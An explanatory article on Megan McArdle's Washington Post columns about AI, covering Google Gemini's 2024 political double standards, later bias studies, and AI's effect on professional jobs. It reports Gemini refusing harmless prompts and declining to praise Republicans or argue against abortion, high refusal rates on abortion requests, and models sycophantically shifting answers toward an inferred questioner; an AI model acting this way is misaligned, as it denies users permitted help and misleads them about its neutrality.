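# Megan McArdle's Washington Post column on artificial intelligence

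## Who is Megan McArdle, and who reads her column?

Megan McArdle (born 1973) is an American opinion columnist at The Washington Post, where she writes mostly about economics, finance and government policy. She studied English literature at the University of Pennsylvania, earned an MBA at the University of Chicago, and calls herself a "right-leaning libertarian". Libertarians believe government should interfere as little as possible with personal and economic choices. She came to artificial intelligence as an economics writer, and her pieces on it focus on the systems' politics, the people whose jobs they threaten and what governments should do about them, more than on how the systems work.

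### From a blog to the Post

McArdle began blogging in November 2001 while working for a construction firm helping to clear the World Trade Center site after the September 11 attacks. She called the blog "Live from the WTC" and signed it "Jane Galt", after John Galt, a central character in *Atlas Shrugged*, an Ayn Rand novel that many libertarians love. A year later she renamed it "Asymmetrical Information", the economists' term for when one side of a deal knows more than the other.

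The Economist hired her in 2003 to write for its website, and in 2006 she founded its economics blog, "Free Exchange". She moved to The Atlantic in 2007 and had become its business and economics editor by 2010. She joined Newsweek and The Daily Beast in 2012, then Bloomberg View, the opinion arm of the financial news company, in 2013. Her subject hardly changed. The World Bank's *Megan McArdle*, a speaker's biography from her Bloomberg years, describes her as writing on "economics, business, and public policy". The Post gave her almost the same brief when it hired her from 1 March 2018, according to its announcement, which the political blog Outside the Beltway quoted in *Megan McArdle Hired as WaPo Columnist*. In the announcement, Fred Hiatt, then the Post's editorial page editor, praised her as one of the "least predictable" writers on policy.

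### What kind of libertarian

As a student, McArdle canvassed for the Public Interest Research Groups, the consumer-advocacy network that Ralph Nader founded, and she has written that the experience sped her move from "ultraliberal" to libertarian. She has distrusted government programmes ever since. In 2008 she criticised the proposed federal rescue of the American carmakers, and from 2009 she argued against national health insurance and against the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform.

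Her health-care argument shows how she reasons about new technology in general. She objected less to the tax bill than to what would happen once government paid for most treatment. She wrote that it would decide what counts as an acceptable standard of care, refuse to fund anything better, and start to control prices. This implies that companies would stop developing treatments nobody would pay for, and patients would lose cures they never heard about. She had the same worry about private business, writing that monopolies fail to innovate whether the state or a company owns them.

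Ezra Klein, then a commentator at the Post, replied that one of these posts ran to 1,600 words without linking to a single study, and that she had made up the only numbers in it. His complaint is fair, because nobody can point to an invention that never happened, so an argument about such inventions needs evidence more than most. The same difficulty makes the argument hard to dismiss outright, and it comes up wherever people debate whether to regulate a technology early.

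On other matters she is less predictable. She attacked Ron Paul, the best-known libertarian politician of the time, over racist passages in his newsletters and his grasp of monetary policy. She supported the Iraq War, which many libertarians opposed, and later admitted she had been partly wrong. In 2005 she wrote a very long post on same-sex marriage that took neither side and asked fellow libertarians to be as humble about social change as they demand liberals be about markets. David Brooks, the New York Times columnist, placed her among bloggers who start from libertarian premises but do not apply them "in a doctrinaire way".

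McArdle's "libertarian-leaning" views combine a strong presumption against government control, especially where it might slow down something new, with some caution about rapid change in how people live. These two instincts are easy to reconcile on health insurance, but they can conflict on AI, which is both a new product and a possible upheaval in people's lives.

### The Post's opinion section changes direction

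The Post's opinion section changed seven years after McArdle joined the paper. In October 2024, Jeff Bezos, the Amazon founder who has owned the Post since 2013, stopped it from endorsing Kamala Harris for president. Several members of the editorial board, which writes the paper's unsigned editorials, resigned, and more than 200,000 subscribers cancelled, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT.

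On 26 February 2025 Bezos went further and announced that the opinion section would write every day "in support and defense of two pillars: personal liberties and free markets". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted his note at length. He argued that newspapers had once felt bound to offer a broad range of opinion, but that now "the internet does that job". The section would still cover other topics, but it would leave views opposed to the two pillars for others to publish. Michigan Public (2025) called this a "sweeping new libertarian vision".

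David Shipley, the opinion editor, resigned after Bezos told him that any answer short of "hell yes" had to be a no. Bezos had recruited him from Bloomberg three years earlier. Will Lewis, then the publisher, backed the new line in a memo to staff, which TheWrap reported in *Washington Post Opinion Editor Quits as Jeff Bezos Sets New Focus*.

People disagreed about the motive. Bezos said that free markets and personal liberties were right for America and that the news business underserved readers who wanted them defended. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some critics thought he was trying to avoid retaliation from President Trump. Nieman Lab (2025), which covers journalism from Harvard, compared the new note with Bezos's defence of the dropped endorsement four months earlier. He had then wanted the Post to stand apart from any ideological agenda, which is hard to reconcile with the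 new note.

In June 2025 the Post named Adam O'Neal, who had worked at The Economist and The Wall Street Journal, to run the opinion section. O'Neal told Fox News that the editorial board's voice was still a "work in progress", and that it might side with the president one day and praise a Democrat on another. Katz (2026) reported in *Washington Post Opinion Editor Adam O'Neal to Step Down After One Year* that O'Neal's farewell memo claimed audience growth and a section on "a sustainable footing". One staff member called O'Neal "a nightmare of a manager", according to a Status newsletter report that Mediaite relayed in *Washington Post Opinion Staffers Reportedly 'Relieved' as Editor Adam O'Neal Quietly Exits*. Mark Lasswell took over as interim editor. Jeff D'Onofrio, acting chief executive since February 2026, became publisher and chief executive in September, as Chitwood (2026) reported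 in *Washington Post Names Jeff D'Onofrio Publisher and CEO*.

McArdle has kept her column through all of this. The Post published her piece on the decline of "woke" politics on 27 September 2026, after O'Neal had left. The Federalist Society's *Megan McArdle*, a short biography from a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, lists her only as a Post columnist, which is thin evidence on whether she also sits on the editorial board. It is safest to treat only her signed columns as her views, and not the Post's unsigned editorials on AI.

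Commentators on the right and the left have tied McArdle to the new policy. In *BEZOS ENERGY*, a post on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, Vazquez (2026) took her June 2026 column against socialism as a sign that Bezos's reforms had taken hold among the paper's "old guard". On the left, in *Throwback Thursday*, Harriot (2026) answered her September column by republishing a 2017 attack on her, under a line presenting her as someone Bezos had hired.

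Neither reading fits the dates well. Bezos owned the Post when it hired her, but that was seven years before the two pillars. When she was hired, she had already been making free-market arguments in public for more than sixteen years, at one time under the name Jane Galt, so she opposed socialism long before the memo. Her first columns on AI also came out in 2024, before the policy existed.

The policy may affect what the Post publishes alongside McArdle's column more than the column itself. Bezos did not explain how an editor should classify a proposal to license AI developers, for example. If that counts as opposition to free markets, Post readers will see McArdle's doubts about regulation without the best case against them on the same page. Bezos also has money at stake, since Amazon sells computing power to AI companies. Truthdig's *One Year Later*, a hostile review from the left, accused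 the section under O'Neal of cheerleading for AI as well as for billionaires and Trump's movement. That charge is against the section as a whole, and applying it to any one columnist would require separate proof.

### Is it a centre-right readership?

In the Post itself, McArdle probably doesn't write mainly for centre-right readers. "Centre-right" here describes people who favour markets and limited government, or are moderately conservative, but don't necessarily back Trump.

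The most direct testimony comes from O'Neal, who told the libertarian magazine Reason in 2025 that it was poor business to depend on "one very similar audience". Mediaite, which quoted the interview in *Washington Post Opinion Editor Resigns After One Year*, described that audience as mostly left-leaning. O'Neal wanted to keep those subscribers and add people like O'Neal's father, who would never have trusted the Post enough to pay for it. O'Neal was hired to change the readership and so had some reason to exaggerate how uniform it was, and the comment was an impression rather than a survey finding. Still, the cancellations of 2024 also suggest a left-leaning readership, since people who drop a newspaper because it failed to endorse a Democrat are unlikely to be Republicans.

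Those cancellations also removed many liberal readers, and the section claims to have found new readers since. The readership in late 2026 may therefore lean less liberal than it did when she published her first AI columns, but it is hard to judge how much less, because a larger audience isn't necessarily more conservative.

The reaction to McArdle suggests that many of her readers disagree with her. The Free Press, an online publication with many readers who are tired of both parties, introduced its interview with her, *The Queen of Unpopular Opinions*, by crediting her with a loyal following and "a comments section filled with backlash". Commenters are a small and unusually angry sample of any readership, so this is weak evidence on its own. But in 2018, Outside the Beltway was also puzzled by the "sheer vitriol" directed at a writer it found polite and "not discernibly partisan".

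The column also reaches people who don't subscribe to the Post. Regional newspapers reprint it for readers who bought the paper for local coverage and whose politics vary by place. Editors there choose which columns to run and commonly write new headlines, which can change the emphasis. Conservative sites also spread the column, but more by citing it as evidence than by reprinting it. Vazquez, for example, presented the socialism column as proof that even the Post had come to agree. Readers who find McArdle that way get the conclusion their side likes and may never see the concessions she makes to the other side.

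On balance, her Post column mostly explains a centre-right view to liberals, and conservatives read it partly as onlookers. This matters for her writing on AI, because a complaint about left-wing bias in a chatbot is harder to make to readers who don't already suspect Silicon Valley of it.

McArdle also speaks directly to the centre-right outside the Post. In 2025, while keeping her job there, she became a contributing writer at The Dispatch, a conservative publication whose founders broke with Trump. The same year she began a podcast, "Central Air", with the journalists Josh Barro and Ben Dreyfuss. She has another podcast, "Reasonably Optimistic". Her podcast remarks are looser than her edited columns and should be identified as conversation when quoted.

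### Her pieces on AI

Some of what she has said about AI is spoken: a TED talk, a podcast on AI governance, and part of the Free Press interview. The main columns are these:

- **2024:** on Google's chatbot Gemini and political bias.
- **2024:** on AI and the professional class, meaning people with degrees who work mainly with words, numbers and ideas.
- **2025:** on AI and the future of work.

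## What did the column say about Google's Gemini, and was it right?

The Post published McArdle's column on Google's Gemini on 27 February 2024. She argued that Gemini applied different rules to the left and the right, and that Google would have to change those rules now that everyone could see them. The double standard she found was real. Her explanation for it is less well supported, and her prediction came true for Google much more than for its rivals.

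### The pictures

Google added image generation to Gemini at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users had found that it drew Black and Asian popes, Vikings and Founding Fathers, and that a request for a German soldier from 1943 could produce an African or Asian person in Wehrmacht uniform. Some users who asked specifically for white people got a refusal. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

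The trouble began with an attempt to fix the opposite problem. Image models learn from huge collections of pictures in which doctors and company directors are mostly white men. Thao Phan's *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* cites a study in which DALL-E 2, an image generator from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, drew white men 97% of the time when users asked for a "CEO" or "director". Retraining a model on better pictures is often impractical, so OpenAI instead had its software add words such as "African" or "Asian" to users' requests.

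Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range is plainly wrong, such as those for a particular historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless prompts as if they were sensitive.

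Raghavan did not explain how Google had tuned Gemini. Thao Phan suspected that Google rewrote prompts, as OpenAI had. Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team before the company fired her, guessed in Time that Gemini had a component for showing darker skin tones. On either account, a rule that improves the results for "a doctor" ruins the results for "a pope" unless the system distinguishes between the two requests.

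### From a joke to a complaint

McArdle's first reaction was relaxed. The Week's *Is Google's new AI bot 'woke'?* quoted her saying that the Catholic Church might have an African pope before long, so she didn't see why people "freak out when Gemini prematurely depicts one". She originally planned a column arguing that Google had rushed out an immature product because ChatGPT threatened its main business, and that too many Black Founding Fathers was a small problem.

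Then users moved on to Gemini's text, and McArdle spent days asking it questions. When she asked for toasts, it praised Democratic politicians, even controversial ones such as Representative Ilhan Omar of Minnesota, but it said every elected Republican she tried was too controversial. RedState's *Even WaPo Admits Google's AI Bots Are an Absolute Disaster* (2024) quoted that passage. The Republicans Gemini refused to toast included Brian Kemp, the governor of Georgia, who had stood up to Donald Trump over the 2020 election. His inclusion mattered to her argument because it ruled out the innocent explanation that Google had made an emergency exception for politicians tied to the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

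When Gemini stopped praising politicians, McArdle asked it to praise journalists. It wrote her a sonnet but refused to praise George Will, a Post colleague she called "only a smidge to my right". Among New York Times columnists, it would praise David Brooks but not Ross Douthat. In a March interview for the Technology Policy Institute's podcast *Navigating Technological Change* (2024), she recalled that Gemini would also argue for abortion access but not against it.

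McArdle took Gemini's answers as evidence of a bias that went beyond one chatbot. For years she had written that big companies and the mainstream media were drifting left, and people had told her she couldn't prove it. A person who applies a double standard can nearly always find a reason why this case is different, but Gemini was too crude to do that. In her view, it reproduced the unwritten rules of tech firms, newsrooms and universities for anyone who typed a question, so users could compare its answers side by side. She called the fiasco a public service for this reason, and said in the interview that Gemini had "said the quiet part out loud". She expected commercial pressure to correct the bias, because a mass-market company can't risk annoying half the country.

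### How good were her tests?

McArdle's tests were informal. She picked the names, and a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single refusal proves little. Ed Morrissey (2024), in *Google's Problems Are Worse Than I Thought*, tried the journalist test for the conservative site Hot Air and got inconsistent results. Gemini wrote six stanzas praising Jake Tapper of CNN but refused to praise Don Lemon, formerly of CNN, who is not a conservative. It told Morrissey that praise would be inappropriate, then wrote five couplets anyway. At least among journalists, Gemini did not treat only right-wing figures as "controversial".

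Other people found the asymmetry she described. In the Washington Examiner's *Gemini, Google’s AI, tells very familiar lies*, Timothy Carney asked Gemini to praise Douthat's columns on abortion, and it answered that it had to stay objective on sensitive topics. It then praised Michelle Goldberg's for their "clarity, compassion, and unwavering defense of reproductive rights". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, acknowledged in a memo to staff, which NPR obtained and Michigan Public carried, that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias".

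McArdle wrote that Google had apparently programmed Gemini to avoid offending the "leftmost 5 percent" of Americans, even if that meant offending the "rightmost 50 percent". She had not surveyed anyone, so the percentages are rhetoric. Her own results also fit them badly, since Gemini praised both McArdle and Brooks, a moderate conservative. The claim holds up better for politicians, because refusing to toast any elected Republican insults roughly half the electorate.

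### Ideology, haste, or both?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, at first accused Google of timidity. After seeing Gemini's text answers, he decided that a company afraid of criticism was unlikely to express such opinions so openly. He blamed Google's culture and wanted the company to remove employees who used it to pursue a political programme and the managers who had let them, including Pichai. Some former staff also blamed the culture. Mind Matters (2024) excerpted a Free Press article in which a former Google AI researcher called the model "just a reflection of the people who trained it".

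Carney objected less to the bias than to the pretence of neutrality. Gemini gave a neutral principle for each refusal but dropped it when the subject was a liberal. Carney called this lying and thought every conservative would recognise it from dealing with the media and universities. McArdle noticed the same inconsistency and was almost cheerful about it. Her reading seems better, because the pretence fell apart within seconds and so hid little.

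Douthat (2024), in *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, thought the right response depended on where AI was heading. If chatbots remain souped-up search, users can laugh at a fanatical one and go elsewhere, but the same foolishness becomes dangerous if their makers build something close to a god. McArdle's confidence that Google would have to back down fits the first case, where users can leave.

Reason magazine published two different reactions to Gemini's images. In *AI Contracts Woke Mind Virus*, Liz Wolfe (2024) took them as more proof that Google was an ideological echo chamber. In *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024*, Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2024) saw them as a clumsy overcorrection in a young technology. Brown wanted rival chatbots with different sensibilities and no government policing of bias. McArdle also rejected Republican ideas for a law or commission.

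Several critics thought politics explained very little. In *Has Google gone too woke?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blamed the errors on "lousy software" that couldn't tell a request for the crew of Apollo 11 from a request for astronauts today. In *Google's mistake with Gemini*, Cathy O'Neil, who blogs as mathbabe, said Google had applied diversity to everything at once because thinking about context is expensive. Mitchell blamed a failure to plan for foreseeable uses of the product. Thao Phan saw racial panic in the uproar, with people who already feared that white people were being replaced seizing on a technical error as proof.

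All of this fits the pictures well, since nobody trying to flatter minorities would have planned images of Black Nazis. But it doesn't explain why Gemini would write a toast to Omar and not to Kemp, and racial panic is a poor answer to a complaint about Republican governors. McArdle herself had defended the aim behind the images, saying in the interview that without some correction a model might never draw a Black doctor.

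She also thought incompetence might be to blame. She wondered which activists and which of its own employees Google feared, but she thought its testers had checked for the bad answers they had in mind and never asked the reverse question. She compared them with social psychologists who concluded that conservatives were authoritarian after asking about deference to priests and police officers. When the questions were about deference to environmentalists, she said, liberals came out as the authoritarians. If she is right, ideology and poor testing were the same failure, since people who share the same politics tend to overlook the same tests.

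Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said the company had "definitely messed up" the images, mostly because it hadn't tested thoroughly. According to Quartz, he also said that Google didn't know why Gemini leaned left in many cases and hadn't intended it to, and that any text model would produce statements that "feel far left" if people tested it deeply enough.

Other evidence supports his claim, self-serving as it sounds. In April 2023, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, confirmed that ChatGPT would write a poem about President Biden but not about Trump, so OpenAI's product failed a version of the toast test almost a year before Gemini did. Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, is even harder to explain with the culture theory, because Gab's staff presumably weren't afraid of progressive activists. The company says it built Arya on "Christian values and conservative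 principles", yet in a 2026 test Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

So a model can lean left against its makers' wishes, and a slanted answer is weak evidence of a company rule. This may weaken McArdle's claim about Google more than her broader claim, because chatbots learn from a huge amount of published text, and journalists and academics probably wrote a good deal of it.

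### Did the rules loosen?

At first Gemini mostly stopped answering questions. Brin said in early March 2024 that it should already be "at least 80% better", according to a Fox Business story reposted by DP Tribune. But Scott Wallsten, who hosted McArdle's interview on 19 March, said it wouldn't answer a lot of questions about anything. McArdle still expected Google to fix it.

A year later, Americans rated Google's models the most neutral in a study of 24 models. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to the models and showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 people. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed, across 180,126 ratings, that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw OpenAI's as the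 most slanted. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* lists Gemini 2.5 as having no slant on 21 topics, a left slant on six and a right slant on three.

Those are perceptions, and the researchers told Fox Business that they were not judging any company's motives. But the results came out in May 2025, two months before Trump's executive order against "woke AI", so the order can't have caused them. Milder political pressure might have contributed, since the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee had demanded Google's internal documents on Gemini in 2024.

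The closest large-scale equivalent of McArdle's toasts was a test by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposite political sides. An AI grader checked whether the two answers were equally deep and helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic was using Claude to grade Claude, but Gemini still scored slightly higher.

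In June 2026 the Post's newsroom, which is separate from McArdle's opinion section, ran a harsher test. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked six models questions from the Westwood study, limited each answer to 30 words, and sorted the answers by whether they argued for the left, the right or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results.

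| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93%. Anthropic pointed out that thirty words leaves very little room for balance, but Gemini did this under the same limit as the other models. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the findings.

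Other methods give less flattering results. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for bias that shows only when answers are compared. They took 50 pairs of opposed subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or pro-choice and pro-life, asked models to argue that each was good or bad, and had another AI compare the tone and framing of the two answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% on an Anthropic-style test of whether it helps both sides, but only 40.5% on even framing. The best commercial model on framing, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4%. The scores don't show which side the differences favor, and some pairs, such as empathy and logic, are debatable. Still, a model may now write both toasts but make one warmer, which McArdle's method would miss.

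The same researchers raised a small open model's framing score from 20.9% to 61.5% using about 1,000 training prompts. That supports McArdle's assumption that companies can fix much of this if they care to.

Gemini also still refuses some requests, especially about abortion. Phan and colleagues measured its refusal rate at 8%, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5. When Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models biographies of their supposed users and found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 5.4% of requests overall but 30% of those about abortion. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the abortion requests.

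It is uncertain how much of the remaining slant reflects fixed opinions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-play conversations and scored them from -100 for most conservative to +100 for most liberal. Seven scored between 19 and 39, and only Grok was near the centre. But *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that models moved well to the right when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, and hardly moved when the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When asked which answer an unidentified questioner would want to hear, 75% of the time they picked the one Democrats prefer. Part of the measured lean is therefore a guess about the audience. McArdle could fairly call this guess one of her unwritten rules.

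McArdle's commercial argument has held up less well. Hall told the Post that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party, as McArdle would have predicted. Yet OpenAI's model gave the most one-sided answers in the Post's test, more than two years after Google's embarrassment over Gemini. Schaul notes that few Americans use AI directly to understand politics, so a slanted chatbot may do little harm to its maker's business unless it is widely ridiculed.

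## What does she expect AI to do to jobs and social standing?

Two months after her Gemini column, McArdle wrote about the people whose work chatbots can do. She expects AI to reduce the income and social standing of the professional class, and she expects professionals to fight harder than factory workers did. She still wants the technology to go ahead. The early evidence partly fits her forecast. The people who seem to have lost work to AI are mostly beginners, while established professionals have kept theirs.

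### Taking their own medicine

*What happens when the professional class loses out to AI?* (29 April 2024) begins with 1973, the year McArdle was born, when the American manufacturing boom was ending. That boom had almost brought the whole country into one middle class. Manufacturing has since shrunk to less than a tenth of employment. When she voted for Bill Clinton, McArdle believed that trade and automation made Americans better off overall, and that government could ease the adjustment by sending more young people to college and retraining older workers for service jobs.

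By McArdle's figures, the college wage premium, or how much more graduates earn than workers without a degree, rose from 40% when she was born to 60% when she graduated and close to 80% by 2024. "Get a degree" was therefore good advice for anyone who could follow it, but it didn't help people who couldn't.

McArdle cited a Congressional Budget Office report that also supported her side of the argument. It found that average household income rose in every fifth of the population between 1979 and 2020, though it rose most at the top. This didn't impress displaced workers, and she now thinks they had a case, because people care about what they produce and where they stand relative to others, as well as what they can buy. She wrote that a retail job or a low-level job in health care carries less status than the old factory job even when it pays as well, and that it often demands "a combination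 of servility and soft skills".

She may have conceded too little. The average income of a fifth of households can rise while many families' incomes fall, because a laid-off steelworker may drop into a lower fifth. The budget office's finding doesn't show that the people who lost factory jobs ended up better off financially, so their complaint may be about money as well as status.

McArdle then applied the history to her own class. She quoted the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wrote in 2002 that technology has favoured skilled workers only since the 20th century. In the 19th century, steam-driven machines replaced many skilled artisans, and she thought AI seemed likely to have a similar effect. It could already do a surprising amount of the work that people do with words and symbols, and would leave humans the jobs it still did poorly, such as chopping vegetables or helping an elderly person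 use the bathroom. She also expected good new jobs and wider prosperity, but thought the wage premium would shrink and incomes would move closer together again, which politicians say they want.

The graduate wage premium can shrink because graduates earn less or because everyone else earns more, and McArdle wrote mostly about the first. In Sweaty Spice's *Like a Broken Clock... The WaPo's Megan McArdle*, a product manager who normally can't stand her work agreed with most of the column but raised the second possibility. With AI's help, a food-service worker might be able to do a job in marketing or programme management. Graduates would then lose their advantage because other workers had moved into better jobs.

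### A revolt by people with better connections

McArdle asked readers to imagine upper-middle-class parents telling their children to face reality and look for steady work in a warehouse. The reprint in the Bend Bulletin (2024), an Oregon newspaper, ends there. In the original, she went on to address parents who would write to say they'd be fine with that, given good health insurance and a strong safety net. She applauded them but doubted they were the majority. She expected "outrage and fear" from most such families, along with demands that government help them keep their position and pass it on to their children.

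Factory workers had responded to their decline by backing protectionism and Donald Trump. Knowledge workers are closer to the centres of power, so McArdle predicted even more destructive battles, "a Ragnarok of the reasoning class". Sweaty Spice quoted that line and disagreed, expecting the owners of capital to squash any such revolt "like a bug".

Some professionals may not need to revolt. The Glittering Eye's *Automating the Professions*, another blogger's reply to the column, argued that software can do a lot of what lawyers do and some of what doctors do, but that both professions have the political clout to keep machines out. The blogger compared this with occupational licensing, which already protects some jobs from offshoring. Rules that require a licensed professional's signature would protect lawyers but not copywriters. McArdle wrote as if the professional class would fight as a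 bloc, but it seems at least as likely to split between people with and without licences.

Graduates stand to lose social standing as well as money. Bruenig (2026), in *Three More Thoughts on AI*, pointed out that physical strength once made people productive, until machines took over much of the heavy work. He argued that intelligence now earns high incomes because of a quirk of current technology, though society treats those incomes as deserved. Another technology could make intelligence matter much less. Bruenig writes from the left, but his argument supports McArdle's. People who have been told all their lives that they earned their place may be furious to lose it, even if they can still pay the mortgage.

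### The Luddites and their descendants

A year later, on 9 April 2025, McArdle gave a TED talk in Vancouver about her own fear of being replaced by AI. Knowt's study notes on the talk, *Overview of AI Concerns and Job Displacement*, cover its whole argument. She set aside doomsday scenarios and talked about work. She had an MBA when she chose journalism, and at her Economist interview she had to explain why anyone would do that. She had chosen it because she loved the work, and AI kept getting better at writing.

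The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early 19th century, were in a similar position. McArdle sympathised with them because they were skilled artisans whose trade really was in danger, and she thought society should face up to such losses instead of calling the victims irrational. But if they had stopped the machines, later generations would have gone without indoor plumbing, mass education and advanced medical care. In her view, people who halt AI out of panic would deprive their descendants in the same way.

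McArdle has made the same argument about health care. The losses from a new technology are easier to see than the gains, which often have no name yet. The argument is stronger when she applies it to the Luddites, because the gains did arrive and anyone can check them.

They were slow to arrive, though. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen calculated that British output per worker rose 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. On his figures, a weaver who was 20 in 1800 could have worked until 60 without sharing in the growth. Wages grew with output only later in the century. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, found earlier gains in building workers' pay, so the length of the pause is in dispute.

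The long-run gain is a good reason not to have banned the power loom, but the wealth of 1900 came too late to help that weaver pay the rent in 1820. Governments can compensate people within their lifetimes, with cash or retraining, but McArdle's own 2024 column explains why this might not satisfy them, since money won't restore any social rank they have lost.

Brian Merchant, who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, thinks they were fighting their employers more than progress. On a podcast, he discussed his interviews with hundreds of workers whose jobs AI had disrupted, in which he saw bosses using new technology as leverage to deskill people (Bateman and Merchant, 2026). If he is right, there were always options besides stopping the machines or accepting them on the owners' terms. McArdle's argument from descendants works well against a permanent halt, but much less well against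 a slower introduction or one that workers can bargain over, because the descendants would still get benefits such as plumbing.

Julian Sanchez raised a different difficulty in The UnPopulist's *Is Journalism Doomed in the Age of AI?*, though he said he was airing it more than endorsing it. It is harder to comfort someone who wanted to be a composer than it was to comfort weavers and farmhands, who were traditionally told that machines would take the drudgery and leave people more attractive work.

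McArdle has given two answers about what work AI will leave for people. In 2024 she named jobs involving vegetables and bathrooms. By the time of her TED talk she was more hopeful, according to Kay in *Lessons from the Luddites on Adapting to AI*, a podcast interview recorded the same day. She imagined people spending more time with their families and finding jobs that provide real human connection. But home health aides already provide human connection, and McArdle had listed low-level health care jobs among those that lower people's status. Care work might gain prestige once it becomes the thing only people can do, but machines have never been able to do it, and it hasn't gained prestige so far.

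### What to pack

McArdle moved from consolation to advice in "If you haven't been worrying about AI, it's time to start preparing", which the Post published on 6 May 2025. When she asked people what they were going to do about AI, she mostly got a blank stare or a shrug. Falls Church Independent's *Column by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes her telling "anyone with a job that involves words, data or ideas" to become an "AI prepper", borrowing a term for survivalists who store food for a disaster.

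Goforth's *A Journalist's AI 'Go Bag'* reproduces McArdle's account of what belongs in an AI version of the emergency bag that preppers keep by the door. The basic supply is skill with the tools, and using a chatbot as a slightly better Google doesn't count. She told readers to follow new releases and spend time every week pushing the systems, at minimum by getting one to do their job. She also suggested asking for a children's book or a solution to cold fusion, because trying teaches you what you could do with AI, whatever the result.

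The journalist at the Falls Church Independent pasted her column into ChatGPT and asked for a reply. ChatGPT took about five seconds to produce one, which argued that people should rely on their curiosity, judgment and "emotional resonance". The journalist thought it sounded close to what a thoughtful colleague might write, which made the reply better evidence for McArdle's warning than for its own argument.

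Her advice makes sense for one person but is weaker for a whole profession, because being good with AI stops being an advantage once everyone is. McArdle's weekly experiments also suit people who love learning better than people who have to be coaxed into it. Bruenig expects AI to make the first group smarter and the second dumber. He has used it himself both to understand web programming better and to avoid learning the software he now relies on for graphs.

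### Who has lost work so far?

Practice with chatbots also does little to help someone who can't get a first job. The Glittering Eye predicted in 2024 that AI would take the cheapest entry-level professional jobs first. It called this backwards, because a firm that hires no junior engineers will eventually have no senior ones.

American data from the following year point that way. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the country's largest payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for firm-wide shocks. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was almost 20% below its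 late-2022 peak. Pay hardly changed, so there was little sign yet of the shrinking premium McArdle expected.

"Exposed" here means that AI could do many of an occupation's tasks, not that a particular employer used it. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger got closer to actual use in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). In data on 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, they identified the firms that had advertised for people to bring AI into the business. Junior employment, but not senior employment, fell at those firms relative to the others, mainly because they hired fewer beginners. The decline was larger for graduates of middling universities than for those from the most or least prestigious ones.

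Danish evidence suggests otherwise. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalism, and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average. They found no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average change of more than 1%. The Yale Budget Lab also found no discernible disruption across the American labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

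These findings can all be true, because twenty-two-year-olds in exposed occupations are a small enough part of the workforce to fare badly without moving a national average. But the Danish study measured who actually used the tools, and its null result is a reason to suspect that higher interest rates or earlier over-hiring explain some of the American drop. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024 and the American data stop in 2025, so all the findings are based on weaker systems than employers have now.

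There is more argument than data about 2026. In *Here's why I'm still not panicking about AI, 88,000 layoffs later*, Rogers (2026) blamed hype for the jobs slump. The number in the title is small compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers lay off in an ordinary month. But layoff counts don't include graduates who were never hired, which is where Hosseini and Lichtinger found the damage.

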